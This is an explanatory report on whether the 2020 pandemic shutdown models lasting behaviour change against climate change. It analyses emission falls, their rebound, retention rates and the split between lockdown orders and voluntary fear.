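# The 2020 pandemic shutdown as a model for lasting behaviour change against long-run risks

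## The claim that the shutdown could be a model

In early 2020, governments across the world closed workplaces, schools, shops and borders to slow the spread of Covid-19, a new respiratory disease. Many people also stayed away from offices, restaurants and airports voluntarily. The word "shutdown" covers both. Traffic, flights and emissions of carbon dioxide, the main gas behind climate change, fell steeply within weeks. Scientists, campaigners and politicians began to ask whether the episode offered lessons for dealing with dangers that build up over decades. Some took it as proof that whole societies can quickly change how they live. Others thought it showed that such changes achieve little and cause much misery.

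### What closed, and for how long

The first large closure was in China, where the authorities sealed off Wuhan from 23 January to 8 April 2020. Western Europe followed in March. *A cross-country comparison of Covid-19 containment measures* (Cascini, Failla and colleagues, 2022) scored five countries each week on nine types of restriction: schools, workplaces, shops, hospitality, personal care, leisure, gatherings, internal movement and orders to stay at home. Each was scored from 0 to 1, and a country entered lockdown when its total rose above 7. By that measure, lockdown lasted ten weeks in Italy from 9 March; eight weeks in France and nine in Spain from 16 March; and six weeks in Germany and ten in the United Kingdom from 23 March. Germany never scored above 7.25, while the other four all reached the maximum of 9.

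On 24 March, India ordered its whole population to stay at home. In the United States, all but five states issued such orders between 17 March and 7 April. *Pandemic responsiveness*, a study of social distancing in the US, reports that this first phase lasted 47 days on average. By the end of March, about three billion people were living under some form of restriction, according to Carbon Brief's *Coronavirus* (2020), a collection of statements from climate experts.

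Schools and borders often stayed shut for longer. At the peak, more than 1.6 billion learners in over 190 countries were out of school, according to the UNESCO count in ReliefWeb's *One year into COVID-19 education disruption*. *COVID-19 and School Closures* records that in October about 25 countries still had their schools fully shut and roughly 50 had only partly opened them. UNWTO's *World Tourism Remains At a Standstill* (2020) found that all 217 destinations worldwide had travel restrictions on 27 April, and that 156 were completely closed to international tourists.

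Even so, the phrase "closing the economy" is imprecise. The United Nations labour agency, ILO (2020), estimated that in mid-May 94% of the world's workers lived in countries with some sort of workplace closure. But only 20% lived where governments had closed all but essential workplaces. Another 69% lived where closures applied to certain sectors or groups, and 5% where governments only recommended them. The agency expected working hours in the second quarter to be 10.7% lower than at the end of 2019. That loss is equal to 305 million full-time jobs, but people would still work nearly nine-tenths of the usual hours.

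### Why people compared it with climate change

The claim rests partly on a numerical coincidence. In spring 2020 the International Energy Agency expected global emissions to fall by at most 8% over the year. *Every little helps?* (2020), a commentary from the UK Energy Research Centre, compared that figure with the 7.6% by which emissions would have to fall every year to hold global warming to 1.5°C. The world therefore seemed to have achieved, by accident, one year's worth of the necessary cuts. But ten successive yearly cuts of 7.6% would leave emissions at about 45% of their starting level, whereas a single fall of 8%, even if permanent, would leave them at 92%.

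The pandemic and climate change also seemed alike. According to *Building a Social Mandate for Climate Action*, both are global, both need individuals to act for the common good, and both require governments to intervene in how people live. Engler, Abson and von Wehrden (2020), in *The coronavirus pandemic as an analogy for future sustainability challenges*, argued that the pandemic resembled climate change, biodiversity loss and food crises "in microcosm and over the short term". By 26 March, the French philosopher Bruno Latour (2020) had already suggested in *Is This a Dress Rehearsal?* that the health crisis prepares people for climate change, though he called this a hypothesis that still needed testing. The activist Greta Thunberg was less guarded, saying that in a crisis "we can act fast and change our habits" (quoted in *AnthroShift in a warming world*).

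### The argument in four premises

Hardly anyone set out the whole case in one place. Assembled from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. The shutdown cut harmful activity, such as flying, driving and burning fossil fuels, by a great deal.
2. The cut came from people changing their behaviour.
3. Such changes last.
4. What worked against a fast threat will work against a slow one.

Conclusion: the shutdown is a model for dealing with long-run risks.

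The premises are harder to defend together than separately. The largest cuts are likely to be in activities that governments banned outright, which reveal least about what people were willing to do. When 156 destinations admit no tourists, a collapse in foreign holidays doesn't show that people no longer want them. The claim about lasting change is limited in a similar way, because even if people do keep new habits once they have formed them, that matters only for the share of the cut that came from new habits.

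Testing these claims requires separating forced reductions from behaviour changes, since "people changed" can refer to either. A *forced reduction* is a fall in an activity because someone banned it, closed it or made it unaffordable, while people's preferences stayed the same. For example, a family cancels its trip to Spain because Spain has shut the border. A *behaviour change* is a different choice by people who could still do what they did before, such as an accountant who keeps working from home on Fridays after her office reopens. The cancelled trip and the accountant's missing commute both appear in the statistics as less travel.

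Whether a change lasts depends on what one compares it with. The *baseline* is the estimated course that a quantity would have taken without the crisis, for example the number of flights airlines would have flown in 2020 had the growth of earlier years gone on. Nobody can observe a baseline. Analysts have to estimate it, usually from earlier trends, and they can disagree about it in good faith. A *rebound* is the return of an activity towards its baseline, or past it, once the crisis is over. The *retention rate* measures how much of the change is left:

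retention rate = (baseline − actual level, at a later date) ÷ (baseline − actual level, during the crisis)

An imaginary railway line has a baseline of 100,000 trips a week. In April 2020 it carries 20,000, a gap of 80,000. Three years later it carries 80,000, a gap of 20,000, so the retention rate is 20,000 ÷ 80,000, or 0.25. A rate of 1 would mean that the whole gap remained, and a rate of 0 that traffic had returned to its baseline. A negative rate would mean that more people took the train than would have without the pandemic. The formula also works for things that increased, such as working from home, because both gaps then change sign.

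The result is sensitive to the choice of baseline and crisis period. If the line would have grown to 110,000 trips by the later date, the gap is 30,000 and the rate rises to 0.375, even though the passenger count is the same. If the analyst measures the crisis by the average gap over the whole of 2020, say 50,000 trips, instead of by its worst month, the original 0.25 becomes 0.4. A retention rate quoted without its baseline and crisis period is therefore of little use. The rate also does not separate motives, because it counts both passengers who have happily taken up cycling and those whose train no longer runs.

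A *slow threat* is a danger whose harm builds over years or decades, so people who act against it see little direct result. Climate change is the standard example, because a driver who gives up her car this year will never be able to point to the heatwave she prevented. In at least one respect, climate change differs from a virus only in degree. Schmidt (2021), in *Are there similarities between the Corona and the climate crisis?*, notes that in both cases the benefit comes some time after the effort; the pandemic unfolded over weeks and the climate changes over decades.

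### Three meanings of "model"

Much of the disagreement in 2020 came from different uses of the word "model". Someone who calls the shutdown a model may mean that it proves rapid change is possible, that it is a template to copy, or that it is a case to forecast from, and each claim needs different support.

The easiest claim to support is that rapid change is possible, because one example is enough. To show that flying or driving can fall very fast, we need to show only that the cut was large. To show that people can change how they live that fast, we must also show that their behaviour changed, which is much harder. Neither claim requires the change to have lasted. But both answer only someone who says rapid change cannot happen. Someone who objects that it costs too much, or that voters will not put up with it for long, can accept both claims and still hold that objection.

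Using the measures of 2020 as a template for fighting climate change requires much more: the cut in emissions must have been large, it must be possible to make it last, and the method must carry over to a slow threat. Behaviour change matters less here, because a government can copy a ban as easily as an information campaign. But a reduction forced by bans can be expected to last only about as long as the bans, so they would have to be permanent. The template would also have to assume that the result is worth what people give up for it. Gernot Wagner, an environmental economist at New York University, put the objection this way in The Christian Science Monitor's *Lockdown lessons offer hope for climate change activists* (2020): "You don't get to zero by locking yourself in and not going out."

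A forecaster can use the shutdown even if the premises are false, but she needs to know how far each one is true: how big the cut was, what share of it people chose, and how much remained after one year and after five. If every activity had gone straight back to its baseline, the shutdown would be useless as a template, but she could still forecast from it, using a retention rate of zero. She also needs some assurance that the next case will resemble this one. Ideally she would have a *reference class*, a set of similar past episodes whose outcomes give her a starting estimate, because one episode can't show how widely outcomes vary.

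### What people said in 2020

The Rapid Transition Alliance was founded in late 2018 to learn from moments of sudden change and apply the lessons to the climate. Early in April 2020, its coordinator summarised an online meeting of campaigners and politicians in *Crisis conversations*, and wrote of the "demonstration effect" of what governments and the public sphere can do (Simms, 2020). The Alliance's *Lessons from Lockdown* went beyond this claim about what is possible, arguing that people can change daily habits very quickly and that the greener changes, such as less unnecessary travel, "could be encouraged to become the new norm".

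Some of the report's evidence is weaker than it looks. It cites Google location data showing that by early May, visits to shops, restaurants and places of leisure had fallen by 78% in the United Kingdom and 84% in Spain. Most of those places were shut, so the figures show a large drop in visits but not whether anyone had changed their mind. The historical examples are more interesting. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single morning in September 1967, against the initial wishes of most Swedes, and Ireland banned smoking in workplaces overnight in March 2004. Both changes lasted, but they were permanent laws, whereas lockdowns were meant to be temporary. They therefore suggest that governments can make a new habit last, but give little support to the idea that habits last unaided. The Alliance seems to have recognised this, since it wanted governments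 to "lock in" the changes with cycle lanes, car-free city centres and encouragement for home working, and warned that good outcomes were "not inevitable" and would have to be fought for.

Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' panel, was more tentatively hopeful. Parliament had convened it in January 2020 to work out how the United Kingdom could reach net zero by 2050, meaning that the country would add no more greenhouse gas to the air than it removed. The panel's report, *The path to net zero*, describes an extra session on the pandemic, held on 16 May under strict lockdown. In a secret ballot, 79% of members agreed that the government should design its economic recovery measures to help achieve net zero, and 93% agreed that government, employers or others should take steps to encourage greener lifestyles as the lockdown eased. One member said the episode "shows how quickly change can be implemented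 if there's a will". Another saw a window "that we must use before people become weary of more change".

In these votes, members said what ought to happen, not what they predicted would happen. They had heard only one presentation on the subject, because it was too early for detailed evidence. Members also differed in how hopeful they were. Of those who had studied travel, 73% said that the pandemic had altered their thinking about the path to net zero, compared with 35% of those who had studied heat and energy use in the home. Some wondered whether the new cyclists would keep cycling through the winter. A few dissented outright, including one who called the climate crisis "confected" beside the real one. Another caveat was that lifestyle change should be "encouraged yes, forced no", as one member put it.

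Three days after that session, the UK Energy Research Centre published its warning that the idea that the slump was good for the climate was "dangerously misleading" and could undermine support for action. The climate scientist Carl-Friedrich Schleussner had told Carbon Brief almost the same thing seven weeks earlier. The centre argued that if isolation and lost independence cut emissions by only 8%, people might well conclude that the sacrifice was not worthwhile. It took the figure to show a limit to what individuals can achieve by changing their behaviour, and saw the remedy as cleaner heating, redesigned cities and less waste.

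The warning about public support is strong. The inference from the 8% fall to the limits of behaviour is weaker, because it assumes that the fall measured individual behaviour, when much of it may have been forced reduction. It also uses a figure for the whole year, including months when most people were living normally. UKERC thought that 2019 might prove to be the peak year for emissions if clean energy projects continued while fossil fuel industries shrank, and it was encouraged by the state's new readiness to intervene.

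The two camps contradicted each other less than their headlines suggest. The hopeful mostly argued that rapid change is possible, while the sceptics mostly denied that a lockdown is a template for it. Mark Maslin, a climatologist at University College London, made both points to Carbon Brief, saying that the response to Covid-19 was "not a model of how to deal with the long-term systemic issues" but offered "major insights" into collective action. People did disagree about how much changes in habits could contribute to cutting emissions. Lorraine Whitmarsh, a climate researcher who advised the citizens' panel, told The Christian Science Monitor that most of what net zero requires has implications for behaviour or lifestyle. Glen Peters of CICERO, a Norwegian climate research centre, suspected that the emissions cut would look disappointing given the upheaval that produced it, and that most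 reductions would have to come from technology.

By December there was some evidence to test these hopes. In *To reach net zero carbon we need sustained action*, Williams (2020) reported that the cut in emissions from the first lockdown had been brief, but still held that the pandemic had shown drastic cuts were possible.

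## How far emissions fell and how fast they returned

The first premise is that the shutdown greatly reduced harmful activity. This is plainly true of flying and driving, but it is harder to establish for carbon dioxide emissions, partly because nobody can measure the world's emissions from day to day. Governments report yearly totals, often months or years late. Instruments record how much CO2 is in the air, but plants, soils and oceans absorb and release so much of it that a few weeks of lower emissions are very hard to detect. In spring 2020 researchers therefore had to estimate emissions from things they could count quickly, such as flights, phone locations and electricity use.

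### From lockdown rules to tonnes of CO2

In May 2020 a team of thirteen scientists, with its lead author at the University of East Anglia, published an estimate that much later research builds on. The team began by grading the restrictions in 69 countries, which together produce 97% of global emissions, and treated American states and Chinese provinces separately. Each place received a daily score from 0 to 3 on a *confinement index*:

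- Level 0 meant no restrictions.
- Level 1 covered rules aimed at long-distance travel or small groups, such as quarantine for arrivals or a ban on gatherings of more than 5,000 people.
- Level 2 covered closures across a whole city or region, or rules that affected about half of society.
- Level 3 meant a national lockdown that kept all but key workers at home.

The team then estimated how far activity fell at each level in six sectors. They used electricity demand in Europe, India and the United States for power stations, and coal use in China and steel output in the United States for industry. They used phone and traffic data for surface transport, which includes shipping, the number of departing flights for aviation, and British smart-meter data for homes. They had to rely on assumptions for public and commercial buildings, and placed the fall there between the falls in transport and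 electricity use.

Finally, they multiplied three numbers for every place, sector and day:

change in emissions = normal daily emissions × the sector's share of them × the change in the sector's activity

Suppose a country normally emits a million tonnes a day, a fifth of it from surface transport, and then enters level 3. The team estimated that transport activity falls by 50% at that level, so the country's transport emissions fall by 1,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 100,000 tonnes a day. Repeating the calculation for the other five sectors and adding up the results gives the country's total change.

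The method is quick and transparent, but it relies on data from a few well-measured places. It assigns the same percentage fall in industry to a lockdown in Peru as to one in Germany, and bases both figures on data for Chinese coal and American steel. It also treats a fall in activity as an equal fall in emissions, although a half-empty bus burns nearly as much diesel as a full one. The team's ranges are wide for these reasons.

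### The fall on 7 April 2020

Global emissions reached their lowest point on 7 April 2020, at an estimated 17% below the 2019 daily average (range 11% to 25%). The drop was about 17 million tonnes a day, from a usual level of roughly 100 million. At around that time, places under some form of confinement accounted for 89% of the world's emissions.

Surface transport contributed 7.5 million tonnes to the fall, or 43% of it. Industry contributed 4.3 million, power stations 3.3 million, aviation 1.7 million and public buildings 0.9 million, while emissions from homes rose by 0.2 million. Aviation had the steepest fall, at 60%, but because it is a small source, it accounted for only a tenth of the total fall. Power stations produce over 44% of the world's fossil emissions, but their emissions fell by just 7.4%, because homes, hospitals, data centres and the factories that stayed open still needed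 electricity.

Emissions in individual countries were 26% lower on average on their worst days. The global fall was smaller because those days didn't coincide. China was already reopening when Europe and the United States closed. A global fall this large and sudden was still probably unprecedented, but it only returned daily emissions to their 2006 level. It was about as large as the normal seasonal swing, which comes mostly from winter energy use in the northern hemisphere.

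Forster and colleagues (2020), in *Current and future global climate impacts resulting from COVID-19*, checked these results using a different method. They used Google's phone location data, which suggested that about four billion people had cut their travel by more than half in April. From this they calculated that CO2 emissions fell by over 25% that month. They meant this as a high estimate, because a factory with few people in it may still burn a lot of fuel.

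The researchers then checked their estimates against measurements of nitrogen dioxide, one of the nitrogen oxides that engines and power stations give off. It lasts only about five hours in the air, so its concentration soon reflects any change in emissions. Because the concentration also varies with the weather, they trained a computer model on readings from 2018 and 2019 to predict what each monitoring station would have recorded in 2020 without a pandemic. In most countries nitrogen dioxide fell about a fifth less than the phone data implied, though in China and India it fell more. This is good evidence that emissions fell roughly as much as estimated, but it isn't enough to tell whether the fall in CO2 was nearer 15% or 25%.

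### The most a lockdown could cut

The East Anglia team noted that their figures gave some idea of how far extreme measures can cut emissions while the energy system stays as it is. The last column of the table below estimates that limit by supposing that every country had applied the strictest level on the same day. The estimate is this report's own calculation from the team's figures, not one of their published results.

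| Sector | Share of global emissions | Change in emissions on 7 April | Change in activity at level 3 | Effect on global emissions with level 3 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 44.3% | −7.4% | −15% | −6.6 points |
| Industry | 22.4% | −19% | −35% | −7.8 points |
| Surface transport | 20.6% | −36% | −50% | −10.3 points |
| Public buildings and commerce | 4.2% | −21% | −32.5% | −1.4 points |
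| Homes | 5.6% | +2.8% | +5% | +0.3 points |
| Aviation | 2.8% | −60% | −75% | −2.1 points |
| **All sectors** | **about 100%** | **−17%** | | **about −28%** |

With the whole world in its strictest lockdown, about 72% of emissions would have continued. The team gave a range for each activity figure. About 82% of emissions would have continued if every sector were at the weak end of its range, and about 61% if every sector were at the strong end. Stricter travel bans would not help much, because surface transport and aviation together make up only 23.4% of emissions. Stopping every car, lorry, ship and plane would still leave more than three-quarters.

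The Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers, calculated in its 2025 Global Carbon Budget, a yearly account of emissions, that reaching net zero by 2050 would require emissions to be about 1.7 billion tonnes lower each year than the year before. A permanent worldwide lockdown would provide only about six years of those cuts, leaving most of the reduction still to be made.

Behaviour change may be able to cut emissions by more than 28%, because that figure is a limit only on lockdowns. Nobody in April 2020 had to eat less beef, insulate a loft or turn the heating down, and emissions from homes went up. Replacing a gas boiler with a heat pump is also a change in behaviour, and no stay-at-home order would bring it about. This is a further reason to doubt UKERC's inference from the small fall to the limits of individual action. The calculation does support a narrower conclusion,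 which still counts against using the shutdown as a template. Using existing machines less, even to a degree that few people would tolerate for long, leaves most emissions untouched.

### Why the temperature hardly noticed

A fall of about 5% in one year has almost no visible effect on the climate, because CO2 builds up in the air. The warming at any date depends mainly on total emissions up to then, and very little on that year's emissions. A brief fall in emissions slightly delays the rise in CO2 but doesn't lower the amount already in the air.

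Emissions in 2020 were about two billion tonnes lower than in 2019. At the 2019 rate, the world emits that much in 20 days, so the fall delayed cumulative emissions by about that long. The effect on temperature can be estimated from the remaining carbon budgets, the amounts of CO2 that people can still emit before warming passes a given limit. CSIRO's *Global carbon dioxide emissions* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, gives remaining budgets of 150 billion tonnes for 1.5°C and 1,035 billion for 2°C. Half a degree of warming therefore corresponds to roughly 885 billion tonnes, and two billion tonnes to about a thousandth of a degree.

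Forster and colleagues had made a much more careful estimate in 2020, before anyone knew how long the restrictions would last. They compared several scenarios with a baseline in which countries met their existing climate pledges. In their "two-year blip" scenario, 66% of April's reduction persisted until the end of 2021, and emissions then returned to the baseline by the end of 2022. They estimated that this would make the world about 0.01°C (± 0.005°C) cooler in 2030 than the baseline.

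Forster and colleagues also had to account for other pollutants, whose effects partly cancelled out. Less traffic meant less nitrogen oxide and so less ozone. Because ozone is a greenhouse gas, this cooled the planet slightly. But factories and power stations gave off less sulphur dioxide, which forms particles that reflect sunlight, and having fewer of these particles warmed the planet slightly. The researchers could not say whether the net effect over the first few years would be warming or cooling.

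Even the estimated cooling of 0.01°C from the shutdown is almost certainly too high. The researchers assumed that emissions would stay about 17% lower (two-thirds of a 25% cut) for well over a year, but emissions fell by 5% to 6% in 2020 and had nearly recovered in 2021.

Their other futures differed in what governments did once the crisis had passed:

- In a "fossil-fuelled recovery", governments supported coal, oil and gas, and emissions were 10% above the baseline by 2030.
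- With a moderate green stimulus, investment moved towards clean energy and efficiency. Emissions were about 35% below the baseline by 2030, and the world was 0.2°C cooler than the baseline by 2050.
- With a strong green stimulus, governments and investors put an extra 1.2% of global output into low-carbon technology and 0.4% less into fossil fuels. Emissions were a little over 50% below the baseline by 2030, and the saving by 2050 was 0.3°C.

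The strong stimulus scenario gave about a 55% chance of keeping warming within 1.5°C. The two-year blip and fossil-fuelled recovery scenarios each had more than an 80% chance of passing 2°C by 2050.

The comparison between 0.3°C and 0.01°C is not quite fair, because the first figure is for 2050 and the second for 2030. The green futures also include three decades of climate policy, with CO2 emissions heading for zero by 2050 in the strong case. A single spending package would not have been enough to achieve this, and the researchers assumed the emission cuts that such investment would produce by 2030. The comparison is still useful for judging the first premise, since it shows that a very deep cut that ends after two years does far less for the climate than a smaller yearly cut that continues.

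### The rebound

Emissions began to rise again within weeks. *Near-real-time monitoring of global CO2 emissions*, a study of daily data for the first seven months of 2020, put emissions in the first half of the year 8.8% below the same months of 2019. By the end of June, emissions had recovered quickly in most countries, except the United States, Brazil and India, where case numbers were still high. China's emissions had passed their 2019 level by early May.

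Researchers using the 2021 edition of the Global Carbon Budget estimated that emissions from fossil fuels and cement fell by 5.4% in 2020, from 36.7 to 34.8 billion tonnes. In 2021 they rose by 4.2%, to 36.2 billion. In *Emissions rebound from the COVID-19 pandemic*, Davis, Liu and colleagues (2022) found nearly the same pattern using data from Carbon Monitor, an international project that began tracking emissions in near real time in 2020. Their totals are lower, at 35.3 billion tonnes for 2019, 33.3 billion for 2020 and 34.9 billion for 2021.

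The uneven recovery helps to explain what caused the fall. In the 2021 edition, emissions from coal and natural gas were already above their 2019 levels in 2021. Only emissions from oil were still well below, as one would expect when many people were still travelling less. Davis and colleagues found a similar pattern by sector. In 2020, emissions fell by 10.9% in road transport, 30.8% in domestic aviation and 56% in international aviation, and all three were still below their 2019 levels a year later. By then, emissions from industry were within 0.2% of their 2019 level, and those from power stations were 1.5% above it.

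Electricity is the most instructive case because clean alternatives were furthest along there. In the second quarter of 2020, power in the major economies became much cleaner, with less CO2 emitted per unit of electricity. Davis and colleagues found that this happened because power companies ran their fossil-fuelled plants less when demand fell. The companies had not replaced those plants, and they ran them again when demand recovered. By late 2021 electricity had become markedly dirtier, as high gas prices led companies to burn more coal.

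There were also large differences between countries:

- Emissions in the United States fell by 9.5% in 2020 and then rose by 6.5%.
- China's yearly total never fell at all. It grew by 0.9% in 2020, despite the closures early in the year, and by 5.7% in 2021.
- Russia's emissions in 2021 were 3% above their 2019 level and Brazil's 8.2% above.
- India had also passed its 2019 level, although the size of the increase is uncertain. Davis and colleagues put it at 0.7%, while the 2021 edition of the carbon budget has 3.8%.

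Many smaller and mostly poorer countries had barely recovered. Davis and colleagues thought that if not for this slow recovery, global emissions in 2021 would probably have been higher than in 2019. Part of the remaining gap below 2019 levels existed because people in poor countries had not yet regained the incomes and work they had lost. That part was a forced reduction, which makes it hard to count the whole gap as a gain.

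### How much of the fall was left in 2021

The retention rate defined earlier gives a more exact answer, but it needs a baseline. One reasonable baseline assumes emissions would have stayed at their 2019 level. Data available at the time showed no growth between 2018 and 2019, and the East Anglia team had expected 2020 to be much like 2019 without the pandemic. The other reasonable baseline assumes growth of 1% a year, close to the average for the 2010s.

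With the flat baseline and the 2021 edition's figures, the gap was 36.7 − 34.8 = 1.9 billion tonnes in 2020 and 36.7 − 36.2 = 0.5 billion in 2021. The retention rate is 0.5 ÷ 1.9, or about a quarter. If emissions had otherwise grown by 1% a year, they would have been 37.1 billion tonnes in 2020 and 37.4 billion in 2021. The gaps become 2.3 and 1.2 billion, and the retention rate rises to just over a half. Actual emissions are the same in both cases, so someone who wanted to argue that the shutdown had a lasting effect could double the retention rate by assuming higher baseline growth.

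The choice of data matters nearly as much, because researchers keep revising their estimates as better energy statistics arrive. Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) reproduces the yearly series from the 2025 edition, in which emissions in 2021 are much closer to those in 2019. In Carbon Monitor's data from early 2022, emissions in 2021 were about 1% below those of 2019, but in a later version, used in the air pollution study *Fingerprints of the COVID-19 economic downturn and recovery on ozone anomalies*, they were 0.5% above.

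The table gives the 2021 retention rate for each dataset. All eight rates are calculated from the published emissions, with the whole of 2020 as the crisis period.

| Data | Flat baseline | Baseline growing by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Global Carbon Budget, 2021 edition | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Global Carbon Budget, 2025 edition | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Carbon Monitor, as used by Davis and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.48 |
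| Carbon Monitor, later version | −0.09 | 0.24 |

The estimates range from slightly below zero to more than half. Revised data lower them with either baseline, so the early estimates probably made the shutdown's effect look more lasting than it was. The revisions also weaken the case for the flat baseline, since the 2025 edition shows emissions growing by about 1% in 2019 after all. On current data, about two-fifths is a defensible figure for 2021 if one assumes growth would have continued at the 2019 rate.

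Each row of the table uses a single edition, because comparing years from different editions can easily produce a rise or fall that never happened. Editions revise earlier figures, and some published totals subtract the CO2 that cement reabsorbs as it ages while others don't. In the 2025 edition, subtracting it lowers the total by about 0.7 billion tonnes, more than the gap between 2019 and 2021.

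Many countries still had restrictions in 2021, and international flying in particular was far from normal, so a fair test of what lasted after the crisis has to use data from later years.

### Emissions since then

In the 2025 edition, emissions were above their 2019 level by 2022, so none of the fall remained relative to a flat baseline. Against a baseline growing by 1% a year, the retention rate was about 0.3 in 2022, 0.2 in 2023 and 0.17 in 2024. The 2024 rate would be zero if the baseline had grown by 0.8% a year instead, and nobody can estimate baseline growth to within a fifth of a percentage point. Perhaps the most telling comparison is between five-year growth rates, which require no baseline and show little sign of the pandemic. In the series that Open Climate Data reproduces, emissions grew by 4.6% in the five years to 2019 and by 4.1% in the following five.

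Oil took the longest of the fuels to recover. It accounted for 72% of the fall in 2020, and its emissions did not pass their 2019 level until 2024. International aviation took longer still. In its 2025 edition, the Global Carbon Project expected the sector's emissions to rise by 6.8% that year, which would take them above their pre-pandemic level. These delays are consistent with some lasting change in how people travel, but their effect is too small to see in total global emissions.

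The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* puts energy-related emissions in 2025 at nearly 38.4 billion tonnes, a new high and 5% above 2019. The agency estimates that they grew by about 0.4% that year, while *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth at 0.7%.

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a small fall of 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, with oil down 1.9%, gas down 0.3% and coal up 0.6%. Emissions are likely to fall in China, the United States, the European Union and Japan, and to rise by 4.4% in India. The global range runs from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, so emissions may not fall at all. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) links the dip to lower oil use during the conflict with Iran, and Glen Peters, who had doubted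 in 2020 that the lockdowns would achieve much, warned that a one-year drop is "not a peak unless it is driven by structural change". Ritchie and Rosado's *Global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels are set to fall in 2026* (2026) also calls it a small reduction within an upward trend.

The fall in emissions during the shutdown is still the largest on record. CSIRO reports that, in the 2026 edition, emissions fell by 5.7% in 2020, compared with 3.3% when the Soviet Union broke up and 1.5% in the financial crisis of 2009. Slower changes have since produced a larger saving. The IEA estimates that the solar panels, wind turbines, nuclear plants, electric cars and heat pumps installed since 2019 avoided around 3 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025 alone, about one and a half times the entire fall in 2020. That estimate depends on a baseline of what people would otherwise have burned, and growing demand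 for energy has more than offset the saving so far. But most of the equipment will keep avoiding emissions for years without anyone having to stay at home.

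## Whether people chose to change or were stopped

The second premise is that activity fell because people changed their behaviour. To test this, a forecaster needs to separate four causes of the fall, because they end at different times.

| Cause of the fall | Example | When the activity should return |
|---|---|---|
| Legal orders | A driver stays in because the state requires it | Soon after the government lifts the order |
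| Fear of infection | A diner avoids a restaurant that is open | When the risk falls, whatever the law says |
| Lost income | A waiter without a job stops buying petrol | When he finds work, perhaps much later |
| Closed services | A commuter's bus no longer runs | When the operator restores it, or never if the operator has failed |

Orders, lost income and closed services force people to cut back. Someone who avoids restaurants out of fear has changed their behaviour in the sense defined earlier, because they could still have gone out. But none of these four causes gives people a reason to keep up the change once the crisis is over.

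People's own choices and government restrictions also reinforce each other, and lost income is especially hard to attribute to either. Guaitoli and Tochev (2022) cite an estimate by Baek and colleagues that each extra week under a stay-at-home order raised a US state's unemployment claims by about 1.9% of its employment. But employment also fell sharply in the worst-hit parts of South Korea, which had no large lockdown. In the simulations of *The unequal effects of the health–economy trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic*, closing all non-essential businesses raised unemployment by 64%, and making people more afraid raised it by 40%.

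### Across the border from Illinois to Iowa

Illinois ordered its residents to stay at home from 20 March 2020. The neighbouring Iowa towns of Davenport and Bettendorf never had such an order, although they share a local economy with Moline and Rock Island in Illinois. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used places like these to separate the effect of the law from the effect of fear. They took phone-location records of visits to 2.25 million American businesses between 1 March and 16 May, and compared businesses in the same week and commuting zone (an area within which people travel to work) but under different rules.

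Visits fell by 60% between the start of March and mid-April. Comparing weeks with and without an order suggests an order halved them. But governments issued orders when the disease was spreading and people were already frightened, so this comparison includes the effects of fear. When Goolsbee and Syverson compared only places within the same commuting zone, the estimated effect of an order fell to about 7%, or roughly a tenth of the total fall.

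Several other patterns in their data suggest that people stayed away out of fear. The busiest fifth of businesses in each industry lost over 70% of their visits and the quietest fifth only about 45%, as one would expect if customers were avoiding crowds. Visits fell further in counties with more deaths. When governments repealed their orders, visits rose by only about 5%, so the orders can't have been keeping away many people who wanted to go. The timing is also consistent with fear, since Americans were already travelling over 20% fewer miles than in January when California announced the first statewide order, according to *Data-Driven Modeling Reveals the Impact of Stay-at-Home Orders on Human Mobility* (2020).

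Sheridan, Andersen and colleagues (2020) found a similar result in bank transactions from Denmark and Sweden. The two countries had similar exposure to the virus, but only Denmark imposed heavy restrictions. Spending fell by about 25% in Sweden and by 4 percentage points more in Denmark.

People did not necessarily choose the nine-tenths of the fall that orders don't explain. Goolsbee and Syverson call this part voluntary, but it is what remains after subtracting the effect of orders, so it includes everything that businesses on both sides of a border had in common, such as lost jobs and closed services. Theatres, for example, lost nearly all their visitors, but people could not have attended cancelled plays. The Swedish figure has the same weakness.

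Orders aimed at particular businesses also had much larger effects than general orders to stay at home. Restrictions on restaurants and bars cut visits to them by almost 30%, while visits to other food shops rose by 27%. Someone who cooks because restaurants are not allowed to serve him has been forced to eat out less, even if the total number of shopping trips barely changes. The study covers mostly shops, restaurants, personal services and leisure, and has no data on factories or airlines.

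### Why other studies give orders a larger role

Estimates of how much government orders reduced movement vary widely. Alexander and Karger (2023), in *Do Stay-at-Home Orders Cause People to Stay at Home?*, found that movement in American counties fell by 6% to 7% within two days of an order. *Causal Estimation of Stay-at-Home Orders on SARS-CoV-2 Transmission* (2020) estimates a 16% reduction. *Impacts of Social Distancing Policies on Mobility and COVID-19 Case Growth* (2020) reports that time spent away from home fell by 12% in Louisiana and 36% in New Jersey after the states' first distancing policies.

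Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as an order. Most states adopted several policies within a short time, and a before-and-after comparison measures their combined effect, along with the effect of any fear growing in the same weeks. A stay-at-home order often came last, when schools and restaurants might already be shut, which left less for the order to change.

In the study with the widest coverage, Caselli, Grigoli and colleagues (2020), economists at the International Monetary Fund, also measured whole packages of rules. They found that across 128 countries, a full lockdown, with closed schools and businesses, travel restrictions and stay-at-home orders, cut movement by about 25% within a week. Over the first 90 days of each country's epidemic, lockdowns and voluntary distancing contributed about equally to the fall in movement. Voluntary distancing contributed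 more in rich countries, where more people could work from home or live on savings and benefits, than in poor ones. This difference is a good reason not to apply American or Scandinavian results to the whole world.

Governments lock down when people are afraid, which makes it hard for any study to separate the effect of a lockdown from the effect of fear. Caselli and colleagues therefore also looked at regions with few cases inside countries that had locked down nationally, and still found that lockdowns had a strong effect. They accept that their estimate of voluntary distancing may be too low, because it includes people's responses to rising case numbers but not to alarming news or the announcement of the lockdown.

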